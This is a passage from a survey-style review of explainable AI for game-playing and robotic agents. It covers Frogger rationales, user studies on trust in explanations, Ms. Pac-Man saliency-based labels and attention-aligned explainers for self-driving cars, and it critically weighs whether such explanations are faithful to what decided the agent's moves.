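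With a 7 × 7 window, the agent has information about only three squares in each direction. A person who reads that the frog moved to have more time to react to cars from either side will expect it to allow for a truck four squares away. The explanation would mislead this person about when the agent is likely to fail.

A person who wanted to correct the agent's plan would also have trouble. The agent's Q-values reflect later rewards, but the agent does not produce a list of future steps that the person could inspect or change.

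The human players in the videos could see the whole screen, so a complete-view explanation might often be closer to the true reason for their moves than a focused-view one. The raters may therefore have been right about the player, though they would have been wrong about an agent that made the same move.

Ratings like these cannot show how an agent chose its moves, even if the moves come from a real agent. A rater sees only the state, the action and the explanation, and judges them by how a sensible person would play. If two agents made the same move for different reasons, the rater would give the explanation the same score for both. The preference for wide-ranging, forward-looking explanations shows what people expect of a mind that plays Frogger well. Designers could use it to identify abilities that users are likely to assume an agent has.

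### How a background in AI changes the judgements

In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl reported that comments from their Frogger studies hinted that people with and without technical knowledge differed, especially in how they judged confidence and understandability. To study this difference, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues repeated the three-robot experiment in *The Who in XAI* (2024) with 96 students from a university AI course and 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming.

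Participants again imagined being trapped in a dome, with robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. This time, all three robots followed the same recorded moves of a trained Q-learning agent. The numerical robot displayed the agent's Q-values, but the researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. Participants ranked the robots on five questions, with no ties allowed. The table shows each group's rankings, where "level" means the researchers found no significant difference.

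| | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Reasons first; statements and numbers level | Reasons and statements level; numbers last |
| Friendliness | Reasons, statements, numbers | Reasons, statements, numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, numbers, statements | No significant differences |
| Willingness to give a second chance | Reasons first; statements and numbers level | Reasons and statements level; numbers last |
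| Understandability | Reasons, statements, numbers | Reasons and statements level; numbers last |

The researchers designed rationales mainly for people without technical training. Yet in this group, friendliness was the only quality on which the robot that gave reasons did significantly better than the one that announced its moves. The result was weaker than in 2018, when people preferred reasons to announcements overall. A smaller preference may have gone undetected. The two studies also used different measures, since the 2018 participants ranked general satisfaction rather than five separate qualities.

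Participants without an AI background valued announcements such as "I will move right" because they could check them against what the robot did, a use the researchers had not expected. A match reassured them that "nothing crazy is going on". This was a sensible use of the announcements, since a viewer can check an announced move a second later but has no way to check the reason for it.

Both groups also showed what Ehsan and colleagues call "unwarranted faith in numbers". Many of the AI students thought they could use the numbers to debug the robot, even though they did not know what the numbers meant. They ranked the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent than the one that stated its actions. Some people without an AI background took their confusion as a sign of the robot's ability. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

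The Q-values were the only display that came directly from what decided the agent's moves, but without labels they were useless to most viewers. Participants liked the robot that gave reasons, partly because of its personality. Viewers found its line "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!" funny, but it does not explain any move.

The groups were similar in age and education, but one consisted of university students and the other of paid online workers. There may have been other differences between them, such as familiarity with technology, so AI courses may not be the only reason their results differed. The researchers recommend rationales for making an agent's behaviour accessible to non-experts. For people who need to know how the agent works in order to debug it, they instead suggest a sentence that the user can open to see the related Q-values.

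### Finding and fixing a robot's fault

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, measured whether explanations helped people work out why a robot had stopped and what to do about it. The simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and it stopped because of one of six faults, each with its own remedy. For example, the object might be hidden or too far away, or the robot's navigation controller might have failed.

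The researchers first tested explanations they had written by hand. They excluded ten people who made no mistakes in the opening round, and so were probably not novices, which left 70 participants. Everyone diagnosed six failures without help and then twelve more. In the second round, one group still received no explanations, while the others received explanations with different amounts of information. The shortest was "Robot could not find the object." Another added context, "because the object is hidden from view", and some also mentioned the last step the robot had completed.

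Das and colleagues measured how much each person's F1 score improved between the rounds. F1 combines precision, the share of a person's diagnoses that are correct, with recall, the share of actual cases that the person identifies:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

People who received context improved more at finding the fault than those who received no explanation (p = 0.0012) or only the failed action (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing the remedy than those who received no explanation (p = 0.007). Many people in *The Who in XAI* were content with a bare statement of the robot's action, but such a statement was less helpful for diagnosing a fault than one that gave the cause.

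The researchers then adapted the Frogger encoder-decoder to generate the most detailed kind of explanation, which included both the context and the last completed step. Unlike with Frogger's training data, the researchers had created each fault in the simulator themselves, so they could write a sentence that named its true cause. The network's input included distances to objects and whether each of the robot's actions was active, completed or failed. After training on simulations of a kitchen, ten versions of the network produced exactly the right explanation for failures in an office 81.81% of the time on average. The researchers used the best version in a second user study.

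This study had 41 participants, who received generated explanations, handwritten explanations or none. The generated explanations helped people find the fault (p = 0.00049). Compared with no explanation, the handwritten explanations significantly improved people's choice of remedy (p = 0.038), but the improvement from the generated ones fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations were as effective as the handwritten ones because the two did not differ significantly. However, with only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

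Finding the fault is also easier than choosing the remedy, because a person who reads that the object is hidden has almost been given the answer. To choose the remedy, they have to apply that information, and the evidence that generated explanations help with this is weaker.

According to Das and colleagues, Frogger-style rationales would not distinguish between faults that look alike. A robot may fail to pick up an object because its arm cannot reach it, something blocks its view, or its software has not separated the object from the background. An untrained annotator who sees the robot stop can only guess the cause. Das and colleagues did not test rationales against their own explanations, but their argument is convincing. In their first study, detailed explanations were especially valuable for internal faults, which people could not see in the scene.

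Their success does not carry over directly to explanations of an agent's choices, because the sentences explain why an action failed, not why the robot chose it. Researchers know the cause of a fault they create, but people who annotate a trained policy's move usually do not know what determined it. Researchers could run a comparable test for a game agent by asking people to predict its moves with and without explanations, as Alabdulkarim and colleagues did with their grid agent. None of the Frogger user studies included such a task.

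### Fluent explanations that are wrong

In 2018, Ehsan and colleagues suggested adding more and more errors to rationalizations to find out how inaccurate they could become before people lost confidence. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation, describes a similar experiment with self-driving cars, which kept the driving the same while varying the errors in the car's explanations. Average confidence in the car's driving fell from 5.16 with accurate explanations to 3.68 with some errors and 2.84 with more. People also became less willing to rely on the car. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) adds that when the explanations were very poor and the driving was difficult, people may have judged them more leniently.

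Participants in the car experiment treated bad explanations as evidence of bad driving, even though the driving had not changed. They could do this only because they noticed the errors. Viewers may be unable to spot a false reason for a Frogger move, because it may match everything on the screen.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check the system's answers. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, along with a language model's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Five groups of 25 people received different explanations or none. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers were calculated from the paper's accuracy scores, given that half the answers were wrong.

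| Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

A reasoning trace is the text that some models generate before they answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. Their figures support a weaker claim, because most of the increase was for right answers, and the rise of two to five points for wrong ones is small for groups of this size. Wrong answers made up the largest share of accepted answers, 47.3%, in the group without explanations. Arguments both for and against an answer reduced the acceptance of wrong answers most, by about six points, and also helped people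 recognize right ones. People who saw summaries of the trace accepted slightly more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones.

In an experiment described in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw an AI system's suggestion. When the two differed, people switched to a correct suggestion 48% of the time and to a wrong one 34% of the time. Written explanations misled people without AI experience the most, with switches to wrong suggestions in 73.3% of cases. Bar charts misled people with AI experience the most, at 59.0%. The bar chart result resembles the AI students' faith in unlabelled Q-values.

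These experiments involved single answers or suggestions rather than an agent's sequence of moves. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) is closer to the agents discussed here because its language models produced plans. In this preliminary study, explanations made no significant difference to trust when the plans were equally correct. The results suggest that people cared mainly about whether the plans worked. However, Frogger viewers who see only single moves have less information for judging whether the agent plays well.

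Reviews of earlier work are more pessimistic. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4, a language model, led people to defer to wrong recommendations. Overall, the evidence shows that people can find an explanation convincing without becoming better at recognizing mistakes, but not that explanations always mislead.

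### Rapport and grounds for trust

Rapport and quick understanding can be reasonable aims even when an explanation is not faithful. Someone who feels uneasy around a reliable robot may not use it, and a friendly sentence could help. Ehsan and colleagues suggest more relatable explanations for companion agents, whose purpose includes keeping people engaged. In a game or a casual conversation, a false reason may do little harm, and a person who only wants a rough idea of what is happening may not need a technical account.

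However, friendly sentences can make people just as comfortable with an unreliable robot. The AI students in *The Who in XAI* had more confidence in the ability of the robot that gave reasons than in either of the others, although all three made the same moves with the same results. Participants were not allowed to rank the robots as equally capable, but their preference could not have reflected a difference in ability.

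The effect may also fade. Participants in both 2019 studies saw the explanations in a single session that averaged less than an hour, and the researchers note that novelty may have influenced the ratings. The researchers had not tested whether rapport would last over weeks of use or after a serious failure.

A person who understands an agent's failures better may have good reason to trust it less, but some researchers still count greater trust as a benefit in itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), a study of 70 people, tested the hypotheses that explanations would help people recognize the causes of an agent's failures, make them more satisfied, increase their trust and reduce their mental effort. The study rightly measures these separately.

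By 2024, Ehsan and colleagues were themselves asking whether AI deserves people's trust, and they criticized treating acceptance as the way to build that trust. They recommend "healthy skepticism" and prompts that make users stop and think before they accept an explanation. Giving arguments for and against an answer, as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, is one way to encourage this.

To decide whether to send a robot across the lava now or wait, a person in the imaginary dome needs to know how often the robot has crossed safely and in what conditions it fails. A sentence about a gap in the boulders helps only if the robot's choice actually depends on such gaps, and fluent wording is not evidence that it does.

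## Ms. Pac-Man: explanation labels built from the agent's value estimates

The Frogger explainers learned from what people said about human moves. In *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2019), Wang, Yuan and colleagues argue that an explainer trained on people's explanations will learn to guess how humans interpret a deep reinforcement learning network and miss the network's own logic. They therefore wrote rules that turn an agent's Q-values into sentences, and used those sentences as training labels.

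They chose the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player steers a round yellow figure through a maze and scores points for eating dots and the occasional cherry. Ms. Pac-Man loses a life if a ghost catches her, but after eating one of the larger pellets, she can eat the ghosts for a short time. Wang and colleagues' follow-up, *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020), gives the rules step by step and adds a test with users.

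Other researchers classify this method differently. Milani and colleagues list the 2019 paper next to the Frogger work, as one that uses "human-provided action-explanation pairs". Saulières puts it under saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) groups it with methods that fill in sentence templates. Milani and colleagues' description does not match the paper, where the labels come from rules applied to saliency maps. But people wrote those rules, and their expectations about the game affect the labels more than one would expect from the objection to human explanations.

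### Removing an object and recomputing the Q-value

Ms. Pac-Man has far too many possible screens for a table of Q-values like the Frogger agent's. The agent instead uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the screen image and estimates a Q-value for each action. Researchers can't tell from the network itself why one estimate is higher than another, but they can change the image and see how the estimates change.

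Li, Sycara and Iyer did this one object at a time in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe the method and test it on people. A program finds the ghosts, dots and other objects by sliding a small picture of each kind across the screen until it matches. It then paints over one object in the background colour and runs the network again. The influence of object o is

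w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where a is the action the agent has chosen, s is the original screen, and sₒ is the screen without the object. An object saliency map shows every object in a shade of grey that depends on its w. Earlier saliency maps used the derivative of the Q-value with respect to each pixel, which highlights a vague region of the screen without making clear which objects in it count.

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man moves right, with a ghost on her left and a cherry on her right, and the network's estimate for this move is 10. Without the ghost, the estimate rises to 13, and without the cherry, it falls to 8. The 2020 rules subtract in the opposite order from the formula above, so the ghost gets 13 − 10 = +3 and the cherry gets 8 − 10 = −2. They then flip the sign for objects that are good for the player, which gives the cherry +2. A positive value now means that the object changed the estimate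 as a person would expect, with the ghost lowering it and the cherry raising it.

These values differ from agent to agent. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two trained agents that chose different moves on the same screen, where a ghost was below Ms. Pac-Man. The saliency map of the agent that went right highlighted the dots on the right, while the other agent's map highlighted the dots above.

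However, an object's value describes its effect on the estimate for one action, while the agent chooses by comparing the estimates for several actions. Adding estimates for moving left to the invented example shows the difference.

| Screen | Q(right) | Q(left) | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | Right |
| Without the ghost | 13 | 14 | Left |
| Without the cherry | 8 | 4 | Right |

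The ghost lowers the estimate for moving right by 3, which alone would be a reason against that move. It is a reason to go right only because it lowers the estimate for moving left even more, by 8. The cherry adds 2 to both estimates, perhaps because a tunnel at the edge of the maze also leads to it, so it doesn't affect the choice between left and right. It could still appear in the explanation as a reason for the move, because its value is +2. A program could catch this by comparing the changes for all the actions, which would take no extra runs because the network estimates every action's Q-value at once.

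Painting over one object at a time can also miss causes. If two ghosts block the same corridor, removing either one leaves it blocked, so both may get a value near zero even though together they caused the agent's move.

### How well people predicted moves from the maps

Iyer and colleagues tested 40 participants from the University of Pittsburgh to see whether the maps help people understand an agent. In one task, participants watched a five-second clip and judged whether three saliency maps belonged to it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

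In the other task, the clip stopped just before a decisive move. Half the participants then saw three screenshots and half saw three saliency maps, and everyone predicted where Ms. Pac-Man would go. Participants with the maps were right 58.0% of the time, which the 2020 paper rounds to 60%, and those with the screenshots were right 56.5% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The maps did not show the maze walls or clearly identify the objects, but the information they gave about values may have made up for this. No group saw the screenshots and maps together, so the study did not test whether the maps add anything to the ordinary view of the game.

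The results varied greatly between situations, which the averages don't show. In one test, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. She went down, as 60% of the participants with maps predicted. But 75% of those with screenshots predicted that she would go left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In another test, participants made better predictions with the screenshots than with the maps.

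Iyer and colleagues warn against the temptation to describe such an agent as seeking food and avoiding ghosts, because it has no knowledge of the rules and has only learned to maximize its reward. The test with the cherry supports this warning. An annotator who watched the agent approach that junction would probably have expected it to turn left, and would have had to invent a reason when it went down.

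As a next step, they suggested producing sentences from the maps, such as "I chose to go right to avoid the ghost". Wang and colleagues took up this idea because they think pictures leave too much to the viewer's interpretation. Milani and colleagues similarly worry that people draw highly subjective conclusions from saliency maps. With written rules, the researchers interpret the maps once, in advance and in the same way for every screen.

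### From object values to a sentence

Applied to the screen with the ghost and the cherry, the 2020 rules work roughly as follows.

1. Compute how the estimate for the chosen move changes without each object. This gives +3 for the ghost and −2 for the cherry.
2. Flip the sign for the good objects, so that the cherry has +2.
3. Keep only the objects with a positive value. Here both remain.
4. Look among these for objects that fit the expected behaviour, which is to chase good objects and avoid bad ones, and use a fixed order of priority to decide which to mention.
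5. Put the move and the selected objects into a sentence. If no object fits, mark the moment as "unexplainable" and skip it.

If the priorities allow both objects, the explanation would be something such as "Ms. Pac-Man goes right to avoid the ghost and eat the cherry."

The 2018 Frogger grammar also used rules to turn game states into sentences, but those rules depended only on the map and the move. Here a ghost near Ms. Pac-Man appears in the sentence only if it lowers the agent's value estimate. This is an advance because two agents that make the same move on the same screen can receive different explanations.

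People still made many of the decisions in this procedure, including which objects are good and which take priority, and they based the rules partly on human explanations. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a group defined the constraints together to avoid subjective involvement "as much as possible". The fixed rules make the labels consistent, since the same values always produce the same sentence, whereas two Frogger players might explain the same move differently. However, the group defining the rules can still agree on a wrong assumption about the agent.

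Step 3 discards the objects that would reveal such a mistake. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is about to eat a large pellet, and the agent has learned that a nearby ghost is then a chance to score. Removing the ghost from the screen lowers the estimate from 10 to 9, so the ghost's value is −1. Because the rules treat an ordinary ghost as bad, they leave the sign negative and discard the ghost. If a cherry on the same screen has a positive value, the sentence will mention only the cherry. The reader will see a sensible reason without learning that the ghost raised the agent's estimate.

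Agents do not always behave as people expect. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues used a different kind of saliency map and found that their Ms. Pac-Man agent was not tracking a ghost that it should have avoided, so they checked the rewards and discovered that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. For such an agent, a ghost might have a value close to zero. The rules would then correctly leave the ghost out of the sentence, but they cannot produce "Ms. Pac-Man is ignoring the ghost", which is what the developers needed to know.

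Fewer than a quarter of the game frames gave a usable sentence. Some of the others may have contained nothing worth explaining, but the method keeps only frames in which at least one object had the effect that people expected. An explainer that learns only from these frames has no examples of an agent behaving strangely. Counting the "unexplainable" moments would be useful in itself, since it would show how often the agent's values fail to fit the human account of the game.

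### Training a network on the rule-based labels

Wang and colleagues trained a network on the labels so that it could also explain frames that the rules did not cover. They trained the 2019 explainer on 19,419 images from 30 games and tested it on 2,050. Each input is five colour frames, which let the network detect movement.

The maze looks the same in every image, and only a few small objects change position. VGG and ResNet, two networks that work well on photographs, produced nearly identical features for different game screens. Wang and colleagues therefore built their own encoder, which scans the image with 10 × 10 pixel filters instead of VGG's 3 × 3. They scored the sentences with BLEU, which measures shared runs of words and which Ehsan and colleagues also used for Frogger. With the same decoder and no selective attention, the new encoder scored 0.487 on the test images for runs of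 up to four words, compared with 0.319 for VGG and 0.224 for ResNet.

They also compared four ways of passing the image features to the decoder. The scores are again for runs of up to four words.

| Attention | How the features count | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All features count equally | 0.635 | 0.487 |
| Global | One set of weights for the whole sentence | 0.236 | 0.221 |
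| Adaptive | New weights for each word, depending on the sentence so far | 0.786 | 0.493 |
| Object | Like adaptive, with extra maps of where the objects are | 0.412 | 0.382 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive attention performs best, but most of its lead over full attention on the training images disappears on the test images, where the difference is only 0.006. Global attention probably does badly because words for directions and words for objects depend on different parts of the image. It is less clear why adding the object locations lowered the score.

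The researchers also checked the words for moves and objects separately. With adaptive attention, the explainer gave the right direction for 88.0% of the training images but only 64.3% of the test images, about the same as with full attention (64.2%). A Frogger explainer received the agent's move as part of its input, but this one had to infer the move from the screen.

Results also varied by object. On the test images, adaptive attention found 99% of the dots mentioned in the labels but only 47% of the ghosts and 2% of the cherries. Full attention found 54% of the ghosts and 52% of the cherries. Wang and colleagues suggest that cherries are difficult because they appear rarely and move quickly. Missing ghosts matters more than missing cherries, since avoiding a ghost is one of the main reasons for a move in the labels.

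These figures may also be too favourable. The researchers chose the training images at random from the collected frames, so a test image may come from the same game as a training image and show almost the same moment. They did not report results for entirely new games.

### What the explainers receive from the agent

The 2019 explainer receives only game images as input, not the agent's Q-values or the saliency maps that helped produce its training labels. If the developers retrained the agent, they would need to compute new saliency maps, generate new labels, and retrain the explainer to update its explanations.

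The labels can still carry some information about the original agent. If its estimates reacted to ghosts only at close range, ghosts would appear in the labels only when they were close, and the explainer could learn this pattern. It would then describe how the agent usually depends on ghosts, but it could not determine whether a ghost mattered to a particular move.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the adaptive attention with a picture in which the weights repeatedly highlight a ghost in the lower right as the explainer produces its sentence. They argue that an explanation can increase trust when Ms. Pac-Man approaches a ghost, because the viewer learns that she is going there to eat a dot. But as with Frogger, the attention weights belong to the explainer, not the agent. Researchers working on self-driving cars have tried to connect an explainer's attention to the controller's.

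The 2020 explainer is more closely connected to the agent because it receives the saliency map along with the game images. If the agent's estimates change, the map changes too, and the explanation can change without new training. But the explainer doesn't have to use the map. It could learn from the images alone that people expect a nearby ghost to be a reason for moving away. A test would be to keep the images the same, substitute another agent's map, and see whether the explanation changes.

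Access to the map also doesn't remove the bias in the labels. When a ghost raises the agent's estimate, the map may contain this information, but no training sentence describes it. The network will still produce a sentence for a moment that the rules would skip as "unexplainable", and that sentence will resemble the explanations of moments that made sense to people. The network was trained so that it could explain every frame, but this ability is a risk in the situations where a user most needs a warning.

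### What users thought of the sentences

The 2020 user test compared satisfaction with the saliency maps with and without added sentences, on a seven-point scale. Average satisfaction was 5.11 with the rule-based sentences and 4.89 without them, a gain of 0.22 points. For the learned explainer's sentences, the averages were 5.08 and 4.93, a gain of 0.15 points. Participants already rated the maps alone well above the middle of the scale.

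Participants who read the sentences also saw the screenshot and the saliency map, so the comparison measures the effect of adding text to the pictures. Part of the gain could have come from having more information, or from text that told people how to read an unfamiliar picture. The test therefore cannot show that a sentence alone is better than a map.

As in the Frogger studies, the ratings cannot show whether the reasons were true of the agent. The researchers could have included equally fluent sentences about objects that didn't affect the agent's value estimate, to see whether people rated them lower. A prediction task like the one Iyer and colleagues used would have shown whether the sentences help people predict moves such as the one past the cherry.

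### Taking the reasons from a decision tree

*Understanding Your Agent* describes a later way to avoid collecting human explanations. The method first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent's policy. For a given state, a program follows the path through the tree that leads to the action and writes out the conditions along that path as text. A large language model then turns this text, along with a few examples, into an ordinary explanation. Because the language model can already write English, the researchers do not need thousands of labelled sentences, and nobody has to decide in advance that a ghost is bad.

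The researchers report that this greatly reduces invented content compared with alternatives. But the conditions come from the tree, which only imitates the agent, and Milani and colleagues point out that explaining such a substitute does not explain the original policy. A tree may choose the same move as the agent on a different basis. Object saliency is better in this respect because it measures the agent's own network, although the rules then discard some of what it finds.

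## Self-driving cars: tying the explanation to what the controller attends to

The 2019 Ms. Pac-Man explainer had its own attention weights, which were not connected to the agent's network. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to make that connection for a self-driving car in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). Their controller, the network that sets the car's speed and direction, computes a map of attention weights over the road image. They trained an explainer to use the same map, or one close to it, when producing a sentence.

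The controller never learns from reward. It learns by behavioural cloning from dashboard videos of people driving.

Kim and colleagues distinguish rationalizations, which justify behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which are based on the system's internal state and represent causal relationships between its input and its behaviour. They write that rationalizations may help people accept self-driving cars but are less helpful for understanding what causes the car's behaviour. They call the explanations from their aligned models introspective, a stronger claim than anyone made for the Frogger rationales.

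### Sentences from imagined driving instructors

The researchers collected their own training data, the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X). It contains 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds each, over 77 hours of driving, with more than 26,000 annotated activities. The annotators were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test. They watched the videos as if they were driving instructors. For each activity, they marked when it started and ended, described it ("The car is moving into the left lane") and gave the reason for it ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping").

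None of the annotators had driven the car. Kim and colleagues thought it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to have drivers justify everything they did, and they acknowledge that the collected reasons are observers' rationalizations. They also concede that no one can currently report what the controller "was thinking". No sentence in the dataset can therefore serve as ground truth about the controller.

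Unlike the Frogger players, who could see parts of the board that the agent could not, the annotators watched the same forward-facing video that the controller receives, so they had little opportunity to cite something outside its view. But they could pause the video and move back and forth through it. One reason in the dataset for a car slowing down is "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". An annotator who has already watched the merge can easily write this, but the controller must choose a speed from what has happened so far.

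To measure agreement, the researchers had two workers annotate each of 998 videos and compared the sentences with CIDEr, a score that counts shared runs of words and gives rare ones more weight. They multiply CIDEr's 0-to-10 scale by 100, so the maximum is 1,000. Where the two workers marked roughly the same stretch of video, their reasons scored 97.49 against each other, compared with 28.39 for reasons picked at random.

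For the 165 clips in which the two workers described the action in identical words, their reasons scored 200.72. When the researchers substituted a reason from a different video with the same action description, the score was 136.72. Much of a typical reason can therefore be guessed from the action alone, since a car that stops has usually stopped for a red light or for traffic. An explainer given the action can score fairly well even if it makes little use of the image.

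### How the controller weighs the image

At each step, the controller receives the last four video frames, shrunk to 90 × 160 pixels, along with measurements of the car's own motion and navigational information. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, turns the frames into a grid of 12 × 20 regions and describes each region i by a list of 64 numbers, xᵢ. The controller then gives each of the 240 regions a weight αᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the controller uses them to form an average:

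y = Σ αᵢ xᵢ

An LSTM, the kind of network that the 2018 Frogger generator used, combines y with a summary of earlier moments, and further layers compute the acceleration and the change of course. The controller's loss is

L_c = Σ [(a − â)² + (c − ĉ)² + λ_c H(α)]

Here a and c are the recorded acceleration and change of course, and â and ĉ are the controller's predictions. H(α) is the entropy of the weights, which is low when a few regions have most of the weight, and λ_c sets how strongly training favours such concentrated maps.

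Concentrated attention maps are easier to read, but they make the controller imitate the drivers less accurately. Without the entropy term, its average error in acceleration was 2.29 m/s². The error rose to 2.68 at λ_c = 100, the setting that produced the best explanations, and to 5.02 at λ_c = 1,000.

Attention weights of this type are above zero for every image region, so areas outside the attended region can affect the controller's output too, contrary to what Kim and colleagues write. A region's influence also depends on its feature values. For example, a region with weight 0.9 and a feature value of 1 adds 0.9 to the average. A region with weight 0.1 and a value of 20 adds 2.0, more than twice as much, even though it looks unimportant on the attention map.

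A high weight also doesn't prove that a region matters. If a region looks much the same in every frame, it can't explain why the car is braking now. The researchers acknowledge that their highlighted regions may have no causal effect. An earlier paper by two of them used causal filtering, which removes highlighted patches that don't significantly affect the output. This eliminated about 60% of the highlighted pixels. The researchers left this step for future work, so the maps that guide their explanations are unfiltered.

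### Strong alignment, weak alignment and no alignment

The explainer is also an LSTM. It produces a description and a reason as one sequence of words, separated by a marker. It takes the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course as input. A second set of attention weights determines how much each video frame influences the next word. The researchers built three versions, which differ in how the explainer weighs the regions within a frame.

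With strong alignment, the explainer receives the averages y that the controller has already computed and has no map of its own. If the controller gives almost no weight to an object, the explainer therefore gets almost no information about it either.

With weak alignment, the explainer computes its own map, and training penalizes it for departing from the controller's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

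D_KL(αᶜ ‖ αʲ) = Σ αᵢᶜ log(αᵢᶜ / αᵢʲ)

where αᶜ is the controller's map and αʲ is the explainer's. Take an image with only three regions, which contain a traffic light, the car ahead and the kerb. The controller's weights for them are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explainer's are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then

D_KL = 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7)

= 1.362 + 0 − 0.195 ≈ 1.17

If the explainer's weights were also 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, every fraction would be 1 and every logarithm would be 0, so the penalty would be 0. The measure is asymmetric because each term is multiplied by the controller's weight. The penalty is therefore large when the explainer gives little weight to a region that the controller weights highly. Extra weight on the kerb increases the penalty only because it leaves less for the other regions.

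The third version, which the researchers call the rationalization model, computes its own map without any penalty. Unlike the Frogger explainer, it still builds its sentences from the image features that the controller's network computes. It also receives the controller's predicted commands. Comparing the three versions therefore tests only whether aligning the maps helps.

### One loss, but two stages of training

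For weak alignment, the complete loss is

L = L_c + λ_a Σ D_KL(αᶜ ‖ αʲ) − Σ log p(oₖ | oₖ₋₁, hₖ, zₖ)

The last sum is the explainer's usual loss over the words oₖ of the annotator's sentence. Here hₖ is the explainer's summary of the sentence so far, and zₖ is its weighted average over the video frames. The researchers set λ_a to 10, so the mismatched maps in the example would add about 11.7 to the loss for that frame.

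Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, froze its weights, and then trained the explainer, although the loss as written suggests joint training. L_c is therefore constant while the explainer trains, and the KL penalty can change only the explainer's attention map.

The sentences therefore have no effect on the policy, as with the separate explainers for Frogger. Freezing the controller before training the explainer also prevents the controller's attention map from shifting towards the objects that annotators like to mention. In joint training, such a shift could reduce the penalty, and the two maps would then agree even if the explainer had learned nothing about how the car was driven before the shift.

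### How much alignment improved the explanations

The researchers compared the generated sentences with the annotators' using three automatic scores. BLEU-4 is the score used for Frogger and Ms. Pac-Man. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) explains that METEOR also allows for synonyms and different forms of a word. CIDEr-D is a variant of CIDEr. People then judged the explanations for 250 randomly chosen video clips, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of three judges rated it so. The table gives the results for the versions the researchers chose for this human test.

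| Version | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr-D | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment, λ_c = 0 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment, λ_c = 100 | 7.1 | 12.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment, λ_c = 100 | 7.3 | 12.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

Weak alignment did best on every measure, but only narrowly with the human judges, who rated 165 of its explanations correct, compared with 160 for the version without alignment and 156 for strong alignment. The paper reports no significance test. Differences of about four percentage points between two independent samples of this size are common by chance, so the human results do not establish any order among the three versions.

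The lead in CIDEr-D is larger, at 7.5 points, but the compared explainers also used different controllers. The unaligned explainer used a controller trained without the entropy term, while the best aligned ones used a controller with concentrated attention maps. When all versions used λ_c = 0, weak alignment scored 64.2, strong alignment 62.2, and no alignment 62.0, so alignment alone added about two points at most. The researchers did not report an unaligned explainer for the controller with concentrated maps, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain such an explainer would also have achieved.

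Giving the explainer the controller's predicted commands seems to have mattered more. The researchers also trained an existing video-captioning network with similar attention but without those commands, and it scored 52.7. The unaligned explainer, which received them, scored about nine points more. The two networks may differ in other respects, but the result fits the annotators' data, in which much of the reason can be inferred from the action.

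*Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared automatic scores for driving descriptions with human judgement and found most of them unsuitable, though CIDEr matched people's opinions fairly well. That is some reason to take CIDEr more seriously than the other scores, but here CIDEr-D and the judges disagree about strong alignment. Scores that count shared words also handle short reasons poorly. "Because the light is green" has a BLEU-4 of 0.67 against "because the light is red", while "as traffic has stopped ahead" scores 0 even if both the light and the traffic explain the stop.

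All three versions were much better at describing actions than at explaining them. The judges, who knew nothing about the controller's workings, accepted 93.5% of the weakly aligned explainer's descriptions and 66.0% of its reasons.

### The same map can accompany a different reason

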